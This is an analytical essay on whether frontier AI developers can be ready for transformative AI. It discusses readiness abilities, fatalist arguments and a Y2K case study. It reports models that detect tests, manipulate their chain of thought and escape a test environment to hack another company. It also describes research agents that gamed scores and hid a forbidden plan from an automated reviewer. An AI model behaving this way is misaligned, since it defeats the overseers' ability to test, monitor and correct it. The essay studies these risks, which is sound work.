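# Can AI developers be ready for transformative AI? Preparation and fatalism in AI laboratories

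## What it would mean for an AI developer to be ready

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that could do most of the work people now do, and they say they are preparing for the arrival of such systems. As senior advisor for AGI readiness at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Miles Brundage had the job of judging how well the company was preparing. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's name for what it is trying to build. On 23 October 2024, Brundage announced that he was leaving after more than six years. In an essay explaining why, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" and that the world was not ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

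According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, a newsletter article on Brundage's departure, he took being ready for AGI to mean roughly "readiness to safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems". He also separated the question of whether a company is ready now from whether it is on track to be ready at the relevant time. A half-built hospital is not ready for patients, but that is a problem only if patients arrive before it is finished. Brundage answered the first question with an unqualified no. He was less definite about whether OpenAI and the world were on track, though he thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him in AI policy for the rest of his career.

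OpenAI disbanded Brundage's AGI Readiness team when he left. The team had advised the company on its own and the world's capacity to manage increasingly powerful AI, according to CNBC's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*. Its economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, and the other members moved to other teams. Brundage arranged for a new Mission Alignment team to take over some projects, but OpenAI disbanded that team too in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI had already disbanded the Superalignment team, which was supposed to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people, in May 2024, a year after announcing it.

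None of this proves that the work stopped, and a company can reasonably want its safety staff to work within its development teams. But OpenAI lost a group whose job was to assess whether the company was ready and report to its leadership, and assessments from inside the company have not been much more encouraging since. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published in September, Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, said he was concerned that no one is prepared for what a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence would bring.

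### What the developers are preparing for

Transformative AI is AI able to change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many authors equate it with AI that can do nearly all the jobs a person could do remotely from a laptop. AGI is an older and looser term. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has collected definitions of it, including one from 1997 about industrial and military operations and OpenAI's, which requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The term "transformative" is useful because it describes an effect on the world, which people can look for without first agreeing on what intelligence is. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

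Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The process can start with people in charge and grow gradually, though journalists often reserve the phrase for the extreme case in which AI does all of this research alone. A frontier developer (or "frontier lab") is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In 2026, these companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

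By late 2026 AI systems were carrying out research projects and doing much of the work of building their successors. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and found that its models' benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers were still directing the work, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), stressed METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that later in November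 an Anthropic mathematician reportedly used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

### Four abilities

Brundage's definition covers developing, deploying and governing, all of it safely, securely and beneficially. That is too much to inspect in one go. For a developer it comes down to four abilities, and an outsider could check each one separately:

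- noticing that a dangerous capability has arrived;
- having safeguards and security that work at that level of capability;
- being able to stop, or to withhold a system;
- responding when something goes wrong.

Noticing is harder than it sounds. The developer sets the model dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a mock company network, and compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability that it has named in advance as the trigger for stronger safeguards or a halt. Developers publish these thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. But the results are informative only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, recognised about half the time that it was in a test, which makes its good behaviour there weak evidence of how it would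 behave elsewhere. Developers also read the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces on its way to an answer, but Pachocki conceded that OpenAI's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". He gave several causes, including that newer models can do more without writing any reasoning down and are getting better at manipulating the reasoning they do write.

A developer can cross some thresholds without any single alarming test result. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report alongside the framework and thought Anthropic had probably already crossed that threshold. The blogger thezvi reproduced her comment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would give its own account of where it stood.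 Anthropic may have crossed the threshold before publishing its own view, which suggests that writing a threshold down is not enough to ensure that a company notices crossing it.

Safeguards have to keep users from turning a model to harmful ends, keep thieves from copying it, and keep the model itself from acting outside its instructions. The words "at that level" in the list above matter most, because a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment for testing) may hold last year's model and fail to hold this year's, even if nobody has changed the sandbox. Pachocki described models as becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. He also wrote that Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Alignment means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. Yet in the same essay he judged that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring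 well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. These claims are consistent because safeguards can improve every year and still fall behind the threats they guard against.

Stopping can mean halting a training run, keeping a finished model off the market, keeping it away from the company's own staff, or withdrawing it after release. This is partly a technical matter, since a company can easily switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall a stolen copy. The rest depends on who has the authority to give the order and whether the company can afford to obey it. OpenAI paused its largest training run in 2026 to tighten security and run more safety tests, which is evidence that it can stop, at least for a few weeks. Rodriguez also reported that outside testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Pausing for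 weeks does not show that a developer could hold back a finished product for a year while its rivals sold theirs.

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). They did not yet ask for a slowdown itself. They described each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow everyone together (full text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). If they are right about the pressure, part of the ability to stop is outside any one developer's control, and a company could do everything in its power and still be unable to stop.

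Response covers what happens after prevention has failed. Someone has to discover that a model is doing harm, cut off its access, trace what it touched, warn the people affected and fix the cause before starting again. This need is no longer hypothetical, since OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that test models had escaped their environment and hacked another company. Outsiders can assess a developer's ability to respond through drills and the record of real incidents. The most informative measure is probably how long a model was out of control before anyone noticed.

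Strength in one of the four abilities only sometimes makes up for weakness in another. A developer that can shut down a model in one minute gains nothing from that speed if its tests never show that it should. A fast response can make up for leaky safeguards when the harm is a stolen password that the owner can change, but not when it is an engineered pathogen that has already been released.

Outsiders could check these things, but that does not mean that anyone does. Brundage complained in 2024 that companies struggle to make credible commitments about safety and to verify each other's safety levels, and that this encourages them to cut corners (Meyer 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). In January 2026 he founded AVERI, a nonprofit that presses for independent audits of AI companies on the principle that they should not, in Kahn's words, "grade their own homework"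 (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage 2026), which he wrote with 47 co-authors and published that same month, proposes four assurance levels, ranging from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification that would hold up even against deliberate deception.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how far practice had advanced by the end of the year. The investigators saw scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers, far more access than outsiders usually get. But Kahn reported in November that Anthropic did not let them assess how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic also kept other findings out of the public version. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could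 show others how to go faster, and he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The worry about helping others go faster is fair, but it applies much less obviously to the split in computing power, which is close to the first thing anyone would ask for to judge whether a company is on track.

### Ready for what, and by when

A developer's readiness depends on how capable the AI is, though people talk about it as all-or-nothing. Brundage disliked the term AGI because it encourages that kind of thinking, as Futurism's *The world is also not ready* noted, and he helped create the five-step scale that OpenAI uses for AI progress. In 2024 OpenAI said the world was on the verge of the second step, human-level reasoning. The fifth is AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. A developer might be well prepared for the second step and far from ready for the fifth, so a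 claim of readiness is not very informative unless it specifies the level.

Even at a single level, AI's abilities are very uneven, because AI does not acquire them in the order that people do. Pachocki pointed out that an AI can be very useful or very dangerous without matching people at everything, as long as it surpasses them at enough things. A model might be mediocre at running an office but brilliant at finding holes in software, and its developer would then need the strongest security long before anyone called the model transformative. The level therefore has to be defined in terms of particular abilities. Readiness for each ability also comes in degrees. A company may catch most but not all attempts at misuse, or take a day to halt a model when it needed to do so within an hour.

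The same holds for the world outside the companies. In an interview that Gold quoted, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026 that developers might have to pace AI so that society has time "to harden around these new capability levels". Hospitals and power companies that have patched their software against today's models are readier for those models, but they may have done little to prepare for the next ones.

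This is why Brundage's distinction between being ready and being on track matters. Being on track depends on how fast the developer prepares and how fast AI progresses, and its safety staff control only the first. Suppose a company needs eighteen months to secure its data centres against models with a certain skill at hacking, and expects its own models to reach that skill in two years. It is on track, with six months to spare. If AI progress runs at twice the expected pace, the models arrive after one year and the company is six months late, even though its preparations are on schedule. METR's central estimate for the pace of AI research at Anthropic was a doubling, but by Kahn's account it thought the true figure could be anywhere from a 30% speed-up to a tripling. In this example, a 30% speed-up would leave the company about two weeks to spare, while a tripling would make it ten months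 late. Any answer to "are you on track?" should reflect that uncertainty, and it can change from yes to no within a year even if the preparations go as planned.

### Three beliefs that people run together

Some people conclude from this that preparing is pointless. They may be relying on any of three beliefs. The inevitability claim is that transformative AI will arrive no matter what actors do, individually or collectively. Fatalism about outcomes is the belief that the result, good or bad, is already settled. Fatalism about preparation is the belief that preparing makes no difference to the result.

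Suppose a hurricane is three days away from a coastal town. The mayor trusts the forecast and knows that the town can't turn the storm aside, so she accepts the equivalent of the inevitability claim about the storm. That doesn't settle how many people will die, and she doesn't think it does. She sends buses to evacuate the low-lying streets, because fewer people will drown if they leave before the storm arrives. She accepts the forecast but rejects fatalism about both outcomes and preparation.

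The harbourmaster, by contrast, thinks everything depends on whether the storm comes in at high tide, and that buses and sandbags are a waste of effort either way. He is fatalistic about preparation but not about outcomes, since he accepts that the tide could spare the town or ruin it. The two kinds of fatalism need different replies. The harbourmaster already agrees that the future is open, so he needs evidence that evacuations save lives.

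Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, shares the mayor's combination of beliefs: he treats the arrival of powerful AI as certain and the result as open. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" lies ahead of humanity. In the next sentence, he calls it deeply unclear whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough to handle the power that is coming.

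The storm analogy makes the inevitability claim look stronger than it is, because nobody in the town is making the storm. People at a small number of companies are making transformative AI, and somebody approves their budgets. Pachocki expects the current path to lead to recursive self-improvement, but still writes that everyone needs to make "a conscious choice on how to proceed", which would make little sense if there were no choice.

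Brundage's verdict does not depend on any of the three beliefs. He concluded that no frontier developer was ready, and he left to work on policy because, as CNBC reported, he doubted that AI would turn out as well as it could unless people made a deliberate, joint effort. If he had thought such an effort made no difference, he would have had no reason to leave for that work or to found an institute fifteen months later.

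## Arguments that no developer can be ready

Brundage wrote that no frontier developer was ready in 2024, but he thought that deliberate work could improve the situation. Others have argued that no developer can be ready, or have made claims that seem to imply it. Their arguments draw on subjects ranging from the history of printing to a theorem about computer programs. Some want AI development to stop, and at least one wants it to go ahead.

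### Nobody can foresee the effects

The economist Tyler Cowen argued from unpredictability in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that The Free Press reprinted. He wrote that most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", protected by their country's power and untouched by truly radical changes in technology. He expected AI to end that calm and thought hardly anyone was prepared for it. He mainly compared AI to the printing press, which he would still choose to have, although nobody in Gutenberg's day foresaw that it would help bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions or spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler.

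He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, treating every specific scenario as unlikely, including the one in which AI kills everyone. He also distrusts the speculation that leads people to expect that scenario. He argues that people who speculate for long enough become gloomy, because it is easier to describe destruction than to imagine how a changed world would work. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", since the calm is ending anyway.

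To show that nobody can be ready for transformative AI, this argument needs two premises. The first is that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of a radical technology, and the second is that nobody can prepare for effects they cannot foresee. Cowen asserts only the first. He supports work on alignment and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures, so he evidently thinks some preparation is worth having.

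Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander gives the example of astronomers seeing a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The fact that nobody could predict what would happen next should not reassure anyone.

Alexander considered three ways to justify Cowen's inference and rejected them all. The first is to judge the risk from past inventions. None of the perhaps one hundred major inventions since farming began has killed everyone, which suggests a risk close to zero. But he could just as easily count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent human species appeared and, by his account, wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a risk close to 100%. The second is to treat extinction as only one of a hundred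 possible futures. This assumes that all hundred are equally likely, and anyone could lower the estimate by thinking up more futures. The third is to count an unproven danger as zero. Some doctors reasoned this way when they said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, before anyone had done the studies. Alexander put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33% and complained that Cowen gave no number, only the phrase "distant possibility".

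Alexander is right that ignorance is no reason for calm, but he was answering Cowen's advice to go ahead. His reply doesn't address the claim about readiness, since the people watching the starship aren't ready for it either. That claim depends on whether preparing requires foresight. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that engineers can tell in advance that a particular reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will eventually do to the world. Similarly, a developer's staff can check whether a test environment has a route to the open internet without a theory of how AI will change society.

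Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, share much of Cowen's scepticism about prediction. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about life in an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, took them to mean that laws passed now to prevent catastrophes from AGI would aim at the wrong targets. Narayanan and Kapoor still want people to prepare, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they advise policymakers to give up "the false comfort of prediction" and build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. For example, a hospital that can run on paper for a week is better off whether its computers fail because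 of an AI agent, a criminal or a burst pipe.

Waiting to react also has a drawback, known as the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, the British scholar of technology policy who described it in 1980. Early in the life of a technology, people can change it easily but don't know what is wrong with it. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. An AI developer can retrain an unreleased model at any time, but two years after release, when thousands of companies have built products on that model, withdrawing it would break those products.

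The dilemma is a reason for developers to preserve their ability to change course later, even if they must give up other benefits to do so. A developer can offer a model to a few customers first, run it on its own servers instead of publishing a copy that anyone can download, and keep the previous model available so that customers can switch back. None of this requires knowing what will go wrong. The argument from unpredictability rules out plans that depend on a single forecast, but it is a much weaker objection to plans that rely on a developer's ability to notice trouble, stop and respond. It is a strong objection to those plans too when the harm cannot be undone, because changing course afterwards would be too late.

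### The first serious failure may be the last

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, build their case on irreversible harm. The title of their book is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean it literally. Their thesis, which *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* quotes in full, is that this will happen if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding. One of the arguments behind it goes like this:

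1. Developers can try out their safety methods only on systems too weak to do irreversible harm.
2. A system strong enough to do such harm will differ from the weaker ones in ways that affect whether the methods work.
3. If the methods fail on the strong system, nobody will get the chance to correct them.

The methods therefore have to work the first time, on a kind of system that nobody has tried them on. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* described this as a gap between Before, when people can observe their failures and learn from them, and After, when "failure kills the observer".

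The usual reply is that AI improves in steps, and that developers can learn a great deal along the way. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, says that roughly the first two thirds repeat a story from blogs and white papers of 2005 to 2008, in which an AI's values warp beyond recognition during a runaway burst of self-improvement. If each model is instead only somewhat more capable than the last, its developer can see where a method is starting to fail and fix it. The reviewer for Lawfare thought that the case for extinction depended on three questions that the book leaves open: what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity.

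The participant on LessWrong had anticipated the point about steps, arguing that however smoothly AI crosses the gap, methods developed on one side still have to work on the other. Whether small steps help depends on the kind of fault developers are looking for. Suppose a company tests a new treasurer by trusting him with a little more money each month. If he is careless, this works well, because he will lose £50 before he can lose £50,000. If he is a patient thief, the company learns very little, because he will account for every penny until the sum is worth stealing, however many steps it takes to reach that sum.

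People who rely on gradual progress have to assume not only that capability will rise gradually, but also that dangerous behaviour will appear while the stakes are low, that developers will recognise it as dangerous, and that they will have time to fix the cause before the next model arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires a sudden change in behaviour, in which a fault stays hidden or looks minor until the system is strong enough for it to be fatal. A sudden jump in capability would make their case easier, but they don't need one.

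There is evidence for both views. After OpenAI's test models hacked another company, people discovered the hack, investigated it and were still able to tighten security, as gradualists would expect. But GPT-6 Astra can often tell when it is being tested, and a model with that ability could behave like the patient thief, whether or not any model does so yet.

The strongest claim I would make is that trials on weaker systems cannot prove that a safety method will work on the first system able to do irreversible harm.

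Some extrapolation always remains, however small the steps, but it won't necessarily fail. Even Yudkowsky and Soares leave open the possibility that a developer with a far better understanding of its systems could be ready, because they limit their thesis to something like today's techniques and understanding.

### Nobody can prove that a superintelligence is harmless

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote in 2012 that people should never let an AI out of confinement. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues quote him in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) and try to give that kind of pessimism a mathematical basis.

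These arguments start from the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a computer program will finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. Roughly, if such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applied it to the program's own code and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted.

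Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that examines any program and its input and always correctly determines whether running it will hurt people. For any program T, we could write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where T can't affect anything outside, and then, if T finishes, does something that hurts people. The new program is harmful exactly when T finishes, so anyone with Harm could use it to find out whether T finishes. Because this would work for every T, it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Harm therefore cannot exist.

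To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program that any computer can run, on input as complicated as the state of the world, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. They define containment as blocking the machine when it would do harm and letting it run otherwise. That requires Harm, so they conclude that perfect containment is impossible. A related result, Rice's theorem of 1953, implies that no general procedure can tell whether a program is superintelligent. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond what they proved.

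*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, points out that the theorem is about a procedure that has to work for every possible program, while a developer needs to check only the one it has built. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, and engineers reason successfully about far bigger programs every day. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

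A useful checker can also decline to answer. One that reports "safe" only when it finds a proof, and "not shown to be safe" otherwise, would reject many harmless programs but never pass a harmful one, which is consistent with the theorem. This checker doesn't meet the paper's definition of containment, which requires letting every harmless program run, but a cautious developer doesn't need that. Alfonseca and colleagues also accept that approximate methods could, at best, bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. They point out that people use phone apps without proof that opening one won't set off a chain of events that starts a nuclear war.

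Alfonseca and colleagues address the point about checking one program. Engineers use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves as it should, on restricted kinds of program such as those that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that a machine restricted in this way could still help with epidemics or climate change. CSER replies that engineers could, in principle, build a very capable AI that did not run arbitrary programs.

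In practice, frontier developers have not designed their models for checking. The models write and run code, and they consist of billions of numbers produced by training rather than instructions that a person wrote and could read. No one has a definition of "harm to humans" precise enough to use in a proof. The theorem does not settle whether a program designed for checking can be proved safe, and for today's models the obstacle is a shortage of methods. CSER itself warns that complex programs may have unintended consequences.

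### Safeguards take too long to build

Even a developer with good methods might finish a safeguard too late, like the company whose models advanced faster than the security of its data centres. If this happens every time, the developer is never ready.

One measure of AI's improvement is the length of task it can do, counted as the time the task would take a skilled person. Suppose a developer starts building a safeguard when its models can do one-hour tasks, and the safeguard takes eighteen months to build. If the task length doubles every seven months, it will double about 2.6 times in that period, and the models will be able to do tasks of about six hours when the safeguard is finished. If it doubles every four months, it will double 4.5 times, and they will be able to do tasks of about 23 hours, or almost three working days.

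The result depends only on the ratio of building time to doubling time. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, the developer has to build the safeguard in a little over ten months instead of eighteen to be no worse off.

These numbers measure the length of tasks, and danger doesn't necessarily grow at the same rate. Writing a convincing fraudulent email takes a person minutes, while translating a novel takes months. A model that can do tasks 23 times as long might be hardly more dangerous if criminals are limited by access to the right materials, or vastly more dangerous if it can now carry out a whole cyberattack without help. The success rate matters too, since researchers often count a task as within a model's ability if it succeeds half the time, and a single mistake may ruin an attack. Safeguards also become obsolete at different rates. A model's ability to work for longer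 might make a sealed test environment obsolete, but not a rule that two employees must approve any copying of the model's files.

#### Getting AI to do the safety research

If AI speeds up AI development, it might also speed up the development of safeguards. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals). Two of the three people named here worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and the automated researchers were agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

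For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before it had any results. It then used the method to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five standard tests (benchmarks). Each score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method had closed, so a rise from 60% to 80% would score 50%. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so that an agent could not succeed by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the others. They also threw out methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and did not let agents copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

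On all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods also kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with experience in AI safety research to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. People submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and on those the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a person. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

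Developers would need an existing model to help align a stronger successor, and a smaller trial comes closer to testing this. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about sixty hours devising training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an audit of simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. But the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and Sonnet 5 was working to improve the score on the same audit that Chen and colleagues used to judge the result.

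This is good evidence that AI can shorten the search for a fix when people already know how to measure the fault. It is much weaker evidence about faults that nobody has discovered, because an agent has no score to improve until somebody builds a test. Some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make it impractical to run hundreds of experiments. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability for this reason. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in a few cases it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and agents that tried harder might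 have succeeded.

Research also takes up only part of the eighteen months. A developer still has to hire security staff, rebuild data centres and persuade its managers to accept the delay, and faster experiments help little with any of that.

#### Counting on slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer the worry about speed differently. They distinguish inventing AI methods from turning them into products, and both from the slow process of people and organisations adopting those products. Methods may improve very fast while the other stages do not. They looked at about fifty uses of software to predict individuals' behaviour, such as assessing criminal or insurance risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Institutions have reason to be careful. One tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds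 of cases in hospitals. People who do take up AI may use it only a little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades, as those of electricity did.

If they are right, a 23-fold improvement in a laboratory doesn't mean a 23-fold change in hospitals and banks, and society has time to adjust. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same work, Narayanan answered the question of how prepared we are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."

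One objection, from *AI is Not Normal Technology*, is that a gradual transformation can still be unlike anything before it. That is true, but it would still give developers the extra time they lack according to the argument from speed. The more serious problem is that some dangers can arise before a new model is widely adopted. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this about deliberate misuse in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. An attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company or satisfy a regulator before using a new model.

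For misuse, they rely on resilience instead. They note that tools far better than any unaided person at finding software flaws have been freely available for years, and that defenders made good use of them. They think restricting access to AI would gain a few months at most before freely downloadable models caught up. They therefore argue that governments should help schools, hospitals and power grids find their own weaknesses, and tighten the screening of orders for synthetic biological material. But they describe governments' efforts so far as underwhelming, which is hard to reconcile with being on track.

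Slow adoption by hospitals and other outside users also does not prevent accidents inside the laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it. But developers adopt their own models faster than anyone else, and OpenAI had a model escape during testing.

A developer also has some control over both speeds. It can use AI to speed up some of the safety work, and it can slow the development of its models, though its employees have said this is hard for one developer to do alone. So the argument from speed shows only that readiness is impossible at some speeds.

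### Safety measures let AI grow stronger before it fails

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that preparation could make things worse. They ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, so she will fall from a greater height. It would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now.

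The three philosophers think AI may be in the same position. They argue from four premises:

- AI will suffer a safety failure at some point. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached when it first fails.
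- If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

The conclusion is that we shouldn't provide safety measures for AI. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, since apparently sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is very hard to believe. They challenge anyone who rejects it to say which premise is false. They don't object to safety measures in general, because sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't help it become more dangerous.

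They consider three responses, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism. Optimists deny that failure is certain. But even a low risk makes failure almost certain eventually if it stays constant. A 1% chance of failure each year becomes about a 63% chance within a century. If the chance instead starts at 1% and halves every year, the total over all future years stays below 2%. Optimists therefore need safety to keep improving faster than the potential damage grows.

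Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards can keep pace with increasingly powerful AI. They argue that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits its reliability. Near-perfect safety also requires finer control than doing damage, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the wall. Using AI to strengthen the safeguards might let them keep pace on average, but a brief lapse could be disastrous once the AI is powerful enough.

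Mitigation means accepting that the climber will fall and putting a net under her. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nets depend on the same fallible people, and that undoing harm is usually harder than causing it. If the net also delays the fall, she climbs higher first and falls further. They allow that the argument might not apply to some measures, such as handles fixed to the rock, which would help her climb and give her something to grab as she fell.

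Holists look beyond the first failure. They may hope that people will learn from a bad failure how to prevent later ones, or that AI's benefits will outweigh even a catastrophe. Other holists think the final catastrophe will come anyway and want to prevent the smaller ones before it. Cappelen and colleagues give an example that counts against their own argument. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. They agree that you should save it, even though the first attack will then be on the town and much deadlier. They reply that the AI case is less certain, and that if AI looks safe it may attract more money and bring the final catastrophe sooner. But they accept that this makes the overall effect of safety measures hard to work out.

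The example shows that making the first failure as small as possible can be the wrong aim, since what matters is the total harm. If failure can be avoided, a safety measure can be worth having even if it would make any failure worse. Suppose that without the measure, failure is certain and would kill 10,000 people, while with it, failure has a 50% chance of happening and would kill 15,000. The measure reduces the expected number of deaths from 10,000 to 7,500.

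The argument also treats every safety measure like a climber's chalk, which helps her reach a more dangerous height. Some measures do work this way. For example, a company might use a stronger test environment to justify training a model that it would otherwise have thought too dangerous. But a test that reveals a dangerous capability, together with a rule that then stops training, is more like persuading the climber to come down while she is still four feet up. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research as a possible consequence of their view. To show that no preparation could help, they would also have to show that developers will continue whatever anyone says to them. Their four premises don't establish this inevitability claim.

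## What earlier disruptions show about preparation

Cowen compared AI to the printing press, but nobody in Gutenberg's day prepared for printing, so its history can't show whether preparation helps. We can learn that from more recent cases, in which people did prepare. In the late 1990s, companies and governments repaired their computers before the year 2000. Before COVID-19, countries built up defences against pandemics, and researchers scored how well prepared they were. Oil companies wrote plans for cleaning up spills, and American nuclear plants changed how they operated after an accident in 1979. People have argued ever since about how much any of this helped.

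### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so their programs would read "00" as 1900 instead of 2000. A program might then calculate the age of a woman born in 1935 as minus 35 and stop her pension. Engineers could correct software but had to replace hardware when the fault was in a chip, according to an article in The Conversation on the Y2K bug.

Estimates of the worldwide bill for Y2K repairs vary widely. *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, written soon after the event, estimated $200 billion to $500 billion, including $100 billion in the United States. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) put the total near £400 billion, then more than $600 billion. Britain alone spent about £20 billion over three years, according to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*.

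Very little went wrong from the Y2K bug. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* recalls that one US spy satellite stopped working for a few days and a man in New York was charged a $91,000 late fee on a video rental.

People soon asked whether the Y2K spending had been a waste. Italy, Russia, South Korea and Paraguay appeared to have prepared much less than the United States and come through just as well. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin judged that most of the spending was, in retrospect, "unproductive or, at least, misdirected".

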